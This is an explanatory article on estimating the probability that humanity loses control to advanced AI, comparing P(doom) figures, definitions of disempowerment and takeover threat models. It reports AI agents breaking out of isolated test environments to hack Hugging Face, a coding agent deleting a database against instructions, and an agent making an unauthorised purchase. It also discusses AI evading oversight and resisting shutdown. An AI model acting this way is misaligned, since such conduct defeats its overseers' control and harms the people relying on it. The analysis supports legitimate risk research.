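# Estimating the probability that humanity loses control to advanced AI: disempowerment, extinction and deep uncertainty

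## What a probability of losing control to AI refers to

AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish probabilities that artificial intelligence will end humanity's control over its own future. Some mean extinction, while others mean what researchers call disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. The figures range from below 0.01% to above 99.9%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they use the same name for different questions.

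The figures mostly concern autonomous general AI, meaning AI that can plan and act over long periods across most kinds of work with little human direction. Some of these abilities exist as of late 2026. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes a year of large leaps in autonomy, hacking ability and the capacity to speed up AI research. In July an OpenAI model broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face during a test that should have kept it isolated, and Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems, as Maxwell recounts in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026). The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the break-in, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Scribner writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that AI would first have to get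 much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The basic worry is that people may be unable to keep directing systems more capable than themselves. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, has expressed about the starkest version of this worry. On the podcast Triggernometry (2026), he compared people facing a superintelligence (a system superior to all humans in all domains) with squirrels facing people. Squirrels cannot plan against a gun or a trap because they have no concept of either. Developers train a system on data and then run experiments to find out what it has learned, and he argues that nobody knows how to make it care about human welfare. A system with some other aim could kill people without hating them, for example by cooling the whole planet so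 that computers run more efficiently. Any method of control would also have to work without a serious failure for as long as such systems exist, which Yampolskiy considers as impossible as perpetual motion.

Yampolskiy admits that the frozen planet is hypothetical, since nobody can predict a smarter opponent's particular moves. The critic Gary Marcus finds that unsatisfying. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but complains that nobody has carefully explained how superintelligence plus a motive would lead to everyone's death. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, rejects the warnings more broadly. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the hacking agents did exactly what people had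 asked, inside badly designed test environments, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Marcus's complaint weakens predictions of extinction more than predictions of lost control, because humanity could lose control and still survive, as squirrels survive alongside humans they cannot control.

### Credence in an event that has never happened

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. One way to measure it is to compare the claim with a random draw. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, ten of them red. Someone who thinks AI is exactly as likely to kill everyone by 2036 as a blind draw is to produce a red ball has a 10% credence that AI will kill everyone by then. People can have credences about events that have never happened. Before a new rocket's first flight, for example, engineers form a credence that it will succeed, based on engine tests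 and how other new rockets performed.

An airline's accident rate is a different sort of number because it comes from counts of flights and crashes, but people easily confuse the two. Axios observed that people inside an AI lab may use a 10% figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most listeners take a percentage from an AI company's head of alignment science for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one. The lack of a track record is a good reason to treat the number as an opinion, but the speaker may still have a degree of belief to report. Geoffrey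 Hinton, a Nobel laureate who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, holds both positions. He gives a figure of 10–20%, and he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted by Scribner).

Readers can check whether a forecaster's credences are consistent even when no one can check them against events. A person's credence that AI will kill everyone by 2036 should not exceed their credence that it will do so by 2100. If loss of control includes extinction, their credence in extinction should not exceed their credence in permanent loss of control.

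### "P(doom)" and the statements of September 2026

The term "P(doom)" comes from the mathematical notation P(A), which means the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum of the rationalist community, which took an early interest in the dangers of AI. It became common in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. The term has no fixed meaning. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and permanent loss of control at 40% could therefore honestly give either number as their P(doom).

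P(doom) returned to the news on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios printed replies from two colleagues who were staying in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (making AI systems act in line with human goals), confirmed that he and others sincerely believe this. He wrote that he personally thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone is ">10% within the next decade", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing advanced systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "extinction (or similarly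 bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years.

Some readers took all this for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had quit two months before his equity would have vested, which answers the charge for him but not for the colleagues who stayed. Marcus, who thinks the prediction absurd, still accepted the posts as evidence of what people at these companies believe. He doubted that their technical expertise extends to how the rest of the world works, or to how a war between humans and machines would go. He seems right to treat the posts as good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence about the future.

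### Outcome, horizon and condition

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks agreed with one another but described different events. Coxon wrote about everyone dying by roughly 2030. Hubinger wrote about a decade ending in 2036. Marks spoke of a few years and allowed for outcomes other than extinction. Only Hubinger gave a number, a lower bound that headlines soon reported as just "10%".

To understand an estimate, a reader needs to know its outcome, horizon and condition as well as the probability. The outcome is the event in question, such as the death of every human. The horizon is the date or period by which it must happen. The condition is anything the speaker assumes will happen first, such as someone building superintelligence. An estimate with such an assumption is called a conditional estimate. Few of the best-known estimates include all three.

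| Speaker | Figure | In the speaker's words | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (September 2026) | Over 10% | "AI could kill all humans" | Death of all humans | Next decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton (August 2026) | 10–20% | "a wild guess" | Extinction in one Axios article, P(doom) in another | Open | Open |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Open | Open | Open |
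| Yann LeCun (2026) | Near zero, no figure | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | P(doom), undefined | Open | Open |
| Roman Yampolskiy (2024 interview and later press) | 99.9% or more | no "good outcome long-term for humanity" | Extinction in the press, several fates in the interview | A century, at the interviewer's suggestion | If people create general superintelligence |

LeCun's position is harder to put on this scale than its reputation suggests. In 2024 he put the probability below 0.01%, lower than that of an asteroid wiping humanity out. His comparison with nuclear war, which Scribner quotes from a post on X, is much less precise because the figure it implies depends on the reader's own estimate of that risk. A reader who puts the chance of nuclear holocaust this century at 10% could take him to mean 1%, while one who puts it at 1% could take him to mean 0.1%. In October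 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, which expresses an attitude rather than a probability. The phrase "zero concerns" in her headline refers, in the body of the article, to the hacking incidents and not to extinction.

A missing horizon can change a figure several times over. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 10% in each decade from now on. The chance of getting through one decade is 0.9, and the chance of getting through two is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. About 7.4 decades remain until 2100, so the chance of a catastrophe by then is

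1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54,

or 54%. The sum also runs backwards. Someone who believes in a 10% risk by 2100, spread evenly, believes in a risk of about 1.4% for the coming decade, a seventh of Hubinger's minimum. If Hinton's 10–20% covers a century, he is much more optimistic than Hubinger. If it covers a decade, the two roughly agree.

The even spread is an assumption, and Hubinger's view does not fit it well. He considers the risk from existing models low, according to Maxwell, and worries about later systems that improve themselves, so on his view the risk rises as those systems get closer. After they arrive, the risk depends on whether people learn to control them. If the risk is the same 10% in the first decade and then disappears, the total by 2100 is 10%. If it halves every decade instead, the total is about 19%. If it rises to 20% per decade and stays there, the total is 78%. Yampolskiy's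 argument fits the high end, because he thinks control has to succeed every year, forever.

The multiplication is also doubtful because it treats each decade's risk as independent. A credence of 10% may instead express doubt about a single fact that does not change, such as whether present training methods would keep a superintelligence under control. In that case, disaster follows the first superintelligence if the methods fail and never comes if they work. Someone who thinks the methods have a 10% chance of failing, and who expects superintelligence within the decade, should then put the probability of disaster at 10% for both the decade and the century.

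People retelling an estimate are most likely to leave out its conditions, but reporters sometimes add one. Hubinger's sentence states no condition, whereas Maxwell's summary says the 10% chance holds "without proper safeguards", which would make the estimate conditional and the unconditional risk presumably lower. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, gave a P(doom) of 50% if artificial superintelligence is created. To compare that with Hubinger's figure, a reader has to estimate the probability that somebody will create it within the relevant period. If that probability is 60%, and there is no risk otherwise, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave two conditions. Axios quotes him as writing that if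 companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that if that happens most people could die. He treats those deaths as a possible consequence of losing control, separate from the loss of control itself.

Yampolskiy's near-certainty shows why that separation matters. IBTimes UK, in *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026), reported it as a probability of extinction within a century. In a 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asked him for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilisation. Yampolskiy asked about the timeframe, and Fridman proposed a hundred years. Yampolskiy then answered by asking about the odds of writing the most complex software ever made on the first try and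 keeping it free of bugs for a century. The figure of "99.99 and many more nines" came from Fridman's introduction. When Fridman asked whether he meant literal extinction, Yampolskiy named several fates. Everyone might die, or suffer so badly that they wish for death. People might lose the work that gives their lives meaning, or they might live safely but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". He sees no good long-term outcome if people create general superintelligence, and in that exchange he did not divide the probability among the bad ones.

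## Defining disempowerment so that it can be estimated

In Yampolskiy's zoo, people live safely but decide nothing. This is easy to recognise as a loss of control from outside, but the residents could find it harder. They might still elect mayors, run businesses and choose their own careers, and they could argue for years about whether humanity had lost control of its future. A probability of losing control means little unless people can agree beforehand on what would count as losing it.

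The philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. This includes extinction. For the cases where people survive, Dung compares the position of all humans under AI to that of chimpanzees today. Whether chimpanzees continue to exist, and how they live, depends on what humans want, and chimpanzees have almost no influence over that.

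Because this definition includes extinction, the probability has two parts that cannot overlap:

P(disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(survival without control)

Someone who puts extinction by AI at 5% and survival without control at 35% therefore has a P(disempowerment) of 40%.

The word "determine" sets too high a standard. Nobody chose global warming, and some critics argue that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more modest standard, in which being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding anything that would happen regardless, such as the sunrise. Humanity has sometimes met that standard. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did so. Disempowerment would mean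 losing the ability to set and achieve such goals.

### Power over people and power to act

Many arguments for worry move from the claim that AI systems will gain power to the conclusion that people will lose it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales shows that this step fails as it stands because it uses "power" in two senses. Power over someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, and when one party gains it illegitimately, another loses. Power to do things is a capacity to act, and several parties can gain it at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich while the patients become healthy.

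The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things. Showing that people would lose anything as a result takes another argument, which differs for each of the three kinds of loss that Bales distinguishes.

Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over a team without dominating it, because the players consent and the training is for their benefit. Philosophers disagree about whether power must be used to count as domination. Bales focuses on power that AI systems actually use, because unused power would follow fairly easily once very capable systems ran armies and economies.

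For AI systems to dominate people in this active sense, they must be strong enough to coerce people but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Bales calls this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Much stronger systems would have little reason to coerce anyone. Coercion must also serve the AI systems better than trade. Countries often find it cheaper to buy what another country's workers produce than to invade it, and an AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation from humans with AI systems of their own.

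Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, because they lack food, shelter or the chance to form relationships. AI systems could cause this without giving anyone an order, by taking the resources people need, so it does not require a Goldilocks zone. But for a few systems to cause it on their own, they would need what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A trading system told to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has such a goal, unlike a system asked for advice on one trade within the next minute. The second system is likely to need only modest resources.

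Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the course of civilisation. It is the closest of the three to Dung's definition, and it also depends heavily on AI systems having broadly scoped goals. A system with a small job has little reason to run the world, unlike one whose goal requires the resources of a whole civilisation for thousands of years.

The worst outcomes, in which all of humanity is left without any means of living well, therefore require AI systems with both the ability and the ambition to take nearly everything. Bales accepts that if AI will be like this, the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong, but considers the existing arguments for it speculative. The advances of 2026, which came after Bales wrote, make the assumptions about ability easier to believe but are much weaker evidence about ambition. An agent that breaks out of a test environment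 to finish a task has shown that it can hack, and perhaps that it ignores limits, but its goal may still be as narrow as the task.

### Control of AI systems and control of the future

Governments and AI companies more often speak of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, applies the term to scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this did not make clear whether a difficult but possible recovery would count. The 2026 wording includes such cases, so loss of control can be temporary.

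Loss of control in this sense concerns the AI systems, whereas disempowerment concerns humanity's future, and either can happen without the other. If a program copies itself across the internet and nobody can remove it at a reasonable cost, people have lost control of the program, but governments may go on running everything else. If officials instead leave all important decisions to obedient AI systems until nobody remembers how to make them, people may have lost control of their future even though no system has escaped. The Safety Report calls this second case passive loss of control and deals mainly with the active kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control.

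Stix and colleagues wanted a scale that policymakers could use, and they began by reviewing 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage. They used that estimate to measure both severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), and sorted the scenarios into degrees:

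- Deviation covers harm that people can contain easily, costing less than about $1.4 billion. Their examples are a coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions and an OpenAI agent that bought something without asking. None of the 12 scenarios was this mild.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fell here.
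- Strict loss of control covers harm that is both maximal and permanent. The remaining four scenarios fell here, and all four were human extinction.

The lower boundary comes from a threshold that the US government used in 2011 to identify cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The upper end of the scale is $550 trillion. Between them the scale is logarithmic, with a score of

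100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion),

so that $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100.

The scale helps distinguish a deleted database from a disaster, but it cannot measure disempowerment. Within each scenario, severity and persistence have the same dollar figure, so the two axes contain only one measurement. More importantly, a world in which AI systems make everyone rich but ignore everyone's wishes might show no economic damage. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because of its uncertain nature. They describe their upper boundary, existential catastrophe, as the point where humanity completely loses control over its future, but only extinction reaches it in their data.

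Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid the problem by treating survival, civilisation and influence as separate things that people could lose. They distinguish three endpoints:

- In human extinction, no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive.
- In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation.
- In permanent human disempowerment, humanity permanently loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of getting it back. People may still be alive and prosperous.

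The endpoints can overlap, so a forecaster cannot simply add their probabilities. If collapse has a probability of 10% and disempowerment 20%, the chance of at least one is between 20% and 30%, depending on how likely they are to occur together.

### Choices a definition has to make

Definitions of disempowerment differ partly in who has to lose power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants. Because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, they ask whether one person lost power in one situation, which can happen without damaging that person's underlying abilities. Humanity could keep control of its future even if this happened to millions of people every day, and could lose control without any manipulative conversations. For an estimate about humanity, the relevant loss of power is one that affects every group of humans.

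A definition must also specify what people lose power over. Chin and colleagues stress that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost control of its caseload, but no AI system has gained control of the court, and the legislature may still be able to fix the problem. If every such loss counted, disempowerment would already have happened and there would be nothing to forecast. The most important decisions are those that let people correct other decisions, such as who commands the armed forces, who makes the law and whether anyone can replace or switch off the AI systems.

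How completely people must lose that power is harder to settle, because influence comes in degrees. Sienicki and Sienicki represent it as a number between 0 and 1 but admit that nobody has calibrated the scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, proposes measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend without supervision. These measures could show a trend, but neither has a natural threshold for disempowerment. Even if AI systems made 95% of corporate decisions, shareholders might still be able to remove all of those systems immediately. A better test is whether people could reverse the arrangement if they tried.

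Permanence is a separate difficulty because nobody can observe it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, so they propose asking why no realistic route back remains. They also insist that delegation, however extensive, is not disempowerment as long as people can take the decisions back. A forecasting question can require both that the loss lasts for a set number of years and that there is evidence people have no way to end it.

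Finally, it seems better to define disempowerment by whether people lost control, and to ask separately whether they agreed to it. Consent matters to domination, as the basketball team shows, and it matters a great deal to whether an outcome is bad. But if consent were part of the definition, a judge would have to decide whether people's approval was genuine in a world where AI systems might have shaped their beliefs.

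### Four difficult cases

The table applies four of the definitions to cases that divide people who otherwise agree about AI. Several answers are inferences from the definitions' wording, because only some of the authors discuss these cases.

| Case | Dung | Bales | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep people safe and rich but give them no say | Disempowerment | Disenfranchisement, possibly domination | Loss of control, if people cannot regain it | Disempowerment |
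| Humans keep the solar system and AI takes the rest | Unclear | Disenfranchisement | Loss of control, if people cannot regain it | Probably disempowerment |
| A small group of humans rules through AI | Not disempowerment of humanity by AI | Not disenfranchisement | Not loss of control | Unclear |
| People approve an irreversible handover to AI successors | Disempowerment, on a literal reading | Disenfranchisement without a takeover | Loss of control, on a literal reading | Disempowerment, on a literal reading |

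The rich but powerless population is the easiest case to classify, because every definition in the table covers it. People who would be happy to live that way can still agree that humanity had lost control, even if they disagree with others about how bad that would be.

Bales discusses a version of the second case in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity would have no say in almost everything that happened from then on, but people on Earth might notice little difference. Bales leaves open whether "disempowerment" is the right word for this. If the AI systems leave Earth alone because humans have weapons that deter an attack, humans still determine their own future within their borders. If the AI systems do so only out of kindness, humans are more like chimpanzees in a well-run reserve, whose safety depends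 on their keepers' goodwill.

Rule by a small group could be as terrible for everyone else as rule by AI. Bales treats it as a form of disempowerment but not as disenfranchisement, because even a lone dictator's whims are a human influence on civilisation. The Safety Report's definition does not cover it either, since somebody controls the AI systems. An estimate should leave this case out of P(disempowerment) and give it a separate number, because its causes and remedies are different. Making AI systems obedient would reduce the risk of a takeover by AI but could help a would-be dictator.

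The handover is the hardest case. Dung's definition, read literally, covers it because humanity could no longer determine its future. But the chimpanzee comparison fits badly, since chimpanzees never chose their position and these successors might be carrying out human wishes. Some people would even count the successors as humanity's descendants. Sienicki and Sienicki consider a similar question about extinction and conclude that anyone who takes this view must first define what makes a successor a continuation of humanity. Without such a definition, an irreversible handover should count as disempowerment even if people voted for it. The vote would also bind later generations who had no part in it.

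### A question precise enough to forecast

A question with exact thresholds can still miss the event it is meant to capture. In a 2022–2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that AI experts considered informative about later catastrophe. The prediction site Manifold published one of them as *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* It resolves yes if any of several events occurs, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election, or cutting off at least 1% of a country's people from a non-trivial part of their money for a year.

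Two readers could probably agree on whether these things had happened. But a bank's overactive fraud filter might meet the second condition while people remained fully in charge of the bank and the country. A commenter on Manifold objected that most people would take the phrase to mean something closer to AI taking over a national government. The objection is fair if the question is meant to measure disempowerment itself, but less so if it is meant as an early warning. Forecasts also differed despite the clear criteria. Manifold's page showed 34%, while the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus showed 7.9% from 16 forecasters.

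Deaths are easier to specify, and in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* the Forecasting Research Institute asks about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. A question about disempowerment needs more words. One possible version is this:

> Will AI permanently disempower humanity by 31 December 2100? The answer is yes if, by that date, either (1) AI systems kill every human being, on their own initiative or on human orders, or (2) a period of at least ten years begins in which AI systems control most of the armed force, energy and computing power on Earth, and no person or group could take that control back, even with the support of nine in ten adults. The second condition can be met whether the systems would resist or people simply could not manage without them, but it also requires that, at the end of the ten years, people have no realistic prospect of ever regaining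 control. The answer is decided by how a majority of five people from 2026 would vote if they had a complete and accurate record of events up to the end of 2110.

The judges are imaginary because real judges might be dead, or might owe their jobs to the AI systems they were judging. Nobody could collect on a bet about this question, but a person can still estimate how likely the judges would be to vote each way.

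Under this definition, a population that is rich but powerless counts as disempowered. An approved handover of control to AI also counts as disempowerment if nobody can revoke it. Rule by a small group does not count as long as the AI systems obey the rulers. Scenarios in which people keep control of Earth don't count either, whatever happens elsewhere. Whether to count these scenarios is less pressing with a 2100 horizon, because nothing can cross more than a tiny part of the galaxy by then.

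The question specifies an outcome and a horizon but no condition. Someone who wants a conditional estimate can begin it with "If someone builds superintelligence by 2050". The thresholds are arbitrary, but changing them can reveal what a forecaster expects. Someone whose credence falls sharply when "ten years" becomes "one hundred years" thinks humanity would have a good chance of recovering. The judges could still disagree about what counts as a "realistic prospect", but they would be disagreeing about a particular world whose full history they would know.

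## Extinction or disempowerment: which outcome to estimate

A forecaster with a workable definition of disempowerment may still prefer to estimate the probability of extinction, which is easier to define and was the subject of most of the headlines of September 2026. The arguments for estimating disempowerment instead are scattered, and many of the people who make them do not use the term "P(disempowerment)". Dung is perhaps the closest to an advocate, since *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes permanent disempowerment the outcome to predict.

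### One forecaster, three probabilities

One person can assign very different probabilities to the two outcomes. People often asked Paul Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and in *My views on "doom"* (2023) he answered several versions of the question separately. He defined AI takeover as a world governed by AI systems, in which people failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. A takeover in this sense need not kill anyone, and he allowed that the result might not even be terrible, but humanity would have given up control over its destiny. He defined powerful AI as AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

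| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that people build, 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover, 9% in other ways, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

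The last row omits the 11% because the 22% already includes those deaths. Any of the three totals could have been reported as Christiano's P(doom). The first two are nearly equal but describe different events, which overlap by only 11 percentage points. In about half of the takeovers he imagined, most people survive. Extinction must be less likely than 20%, because that figure covers any outcome in which more than half of humans die.

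His P(disempowerment), which no row gives exactly, would be around 22%, or higher if AI systems end up in charge in some of the dystopias. He did not want anyone to rely on the numbers, which he said had half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day and 33% another without having learned anything new. Only the 15% was closely related to his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

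Christiano has since sounded more worried. In September 2026 he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). A "meaningful risk" could still be 22%, and neither Semafor nor Axios reported a new percentage. But he also said he expects permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, which presumably means he thinks it more likely than not. In his 2023 post, he put the probability of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. Today's alignment work is more than no effort, so he is probably more pessimistic now. The comparison is loose because superintelligence is a stronger assumption than AI that can replace human workers. The table is best read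 as his view in 2023.

### From losing control to extinction

Some people see no gap between the outcomes because they think a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. Their disagreement with Christiano is about the second factor in this equation:

P(extinction) = P(disempowerment) × P(extinction | disempowerment)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation holds whenever extinction counts as a form of disempowerment. Suppose two people both put extinction at 9%. One thinks humanity will probably keep control but would almost certainly die out if it lost control (10% × 90%). The other is nearly sure that humanity will lose control, but to systems that will probably keep people alive (90% × 10%). They would want very different things from a government, but would give the same answer in a survey that covered only extinction.

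Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate the second factor in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and starts with the most likely way for everyone to die, as a by-product of industry. AI systems that expand their factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart. People would survive only if the systems had some reason to keep them alive.

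That reason could be very weak, because keeping people alive is cheap. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. The systems might care about people slightly, or some other party that cares might pay them to. He gives about an 85% chance that they have at least this much motivation and about a 20% chance that it would not be enough. The systems might be too impatient to wait a month, for example, or be racing one another. They might also never get round to it, much as human organisations neglect their tiniest priorities. That leaves

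0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7,

or a 70% chance that slight concern exists and saves people from the factories. Some systems might care a good deal more than slightly, and some might not want to expand quickly at all. After allowing for both, he puts extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want people dead and 5% for killing that helps them win or hold on to power. The total is roughly 25%.

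Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and the extinction estimate depends almost entirely on the 85%. One reader accepted the framework but put the probability that AI systems would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that training good enough to give them real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. On Greenblatt's own reasoning, systems with no such motive kill everyone, so replacing the 85% with the reader's figure raises the probability of extinction from 25% to 85% or more.

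The philosopher William MacAskill's view is closer to Greenblatt's. Replying to Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill estimated that present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so for humans to survive, only a tiny fraction of AI systems would need to care about them a tiny amount. He put the chance that the human species survives past 2100, if it is disempowered, above 50% and perhaps at 80% or more.

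These estimates of extinction given loss of control range from 20% or less to 85% or more. There is little evidence to test them against, because they depend on the weak preferences of systems that do not exist. Researchers can at least study whether today's systems evade oversight or exceed their instructions, which provides some evidence about the probability of losing control. This is a practical reason to estimate disempowerment first.

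Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Levels of Doom* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, thinks many of Yudkowsky's arguments still work if the AI systems care just enough to preserve humanity in some form, at least for a while. They would then support the conclusion that disempowerment, rather than death, is nearly inevitable. The objection that AI would have no reason to kill people therefore leaves most of the argument unanswered, at least for anyone who considers disempowerment about as serious as death.

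This is true of only some objections. Marcus's complaint applies only to extinction, but LeCun's view that good engineering can prevent the accidents counts against both outcomes if it is right. So does Bales's point about broadly scoped goals. Removing the last step from an argument for extinction makes the conclusion more likely, but any flaws in the earlier steps remain.

A case from 2026 shows how much the last step can matter. Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow. Taken together, these give

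0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09.

Shlegeris's estimate is therefore about 35% or about 9%, depending on the outcome. The 35% is closer to a minimum for P(disempowerment) than a full estimate of it, because it leaves out loss of control without a takeover.

The 9% is easy to misread because Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. If AI took over in 2036, the last person could die as late as 2336. Evan Hubinger's similar figure of over 10% covers the death of all humans within a decade. Shlegeris's answer to Hubinger's question would have to be below 9%, which might make him sound fairly relaxed even though he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance of AI taking over by 2036.

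### Mistakes that nobody can correct

While people remain in control, they can respond to a disaster by repealing a law or replacing an AI system. Once they have permanently lost control, their survival depends on the AI systems' goals. Even if extinction follows decades later, people will have had their last chance to prevent it before they lost control. Someone who wants to know how long humanity has to act should therefore estimate when it might lose control, rather than when it might go extinct.

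In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses the related idea of a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI from eliminating humanity if it wanted to do so. The AI might be able to eliminate humanity immediately, or it might run so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, this point comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

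The point of no return need not involve any deaths, though, or even be bad. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass it will want to eliminate humanity, which leaves 80% for futures in which they could but do not want to. Whether people are disempowered in those futures depends on whether the systems would hand back control if asked. If they would, people can still correct mistakes, with the AI systems' help. An estimator who equates "people could not stop a hostile AI" with "people have lost control" will get a very high probability that includes some excellent futures.

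Hutchinson offers a different reply to the argument from irreversibility. As a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the distant future, she considers extinction the clearest example of an event with permanent effects. Most attempts to shape the far future stop having any effect within years or centuries, and new technology has often overturned whoever held power. On this view, much disempowerment that seems permanent would turn out to be temporary.

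She gives two reasons for doubting her own argument. Advanced AI might make regimes much more durable, for example by keeping a dictator alive indefinitely. And preventing extinction this decade changes little in the long run if humanity dies out a few decades later. Even if her argument holds, it is a reason to lower P(disempowerment), which by definition includes only permanent losses, and not a reason to estimate extinction instead.

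MacAskill disagrees with her about what is at stake. He thinks that in essentially every world where AI disempowers humanity, AI goes on to settle other star systems. On this view, some kind of civilisation continues whether or not people survive, and AI safety is about who guides it. Disempowerment then matters more than extinction to anyone who cares mainly about the far future, though people who care mainly about their children may think extinction matters more.

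The ambiguity of "doom" is a weaker argument for disempowerment than it first appears, though Alexander's numbers show how much it can matter. His P(doom) of 20% refers to AI systems that eliminate humanity, but if they do not, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

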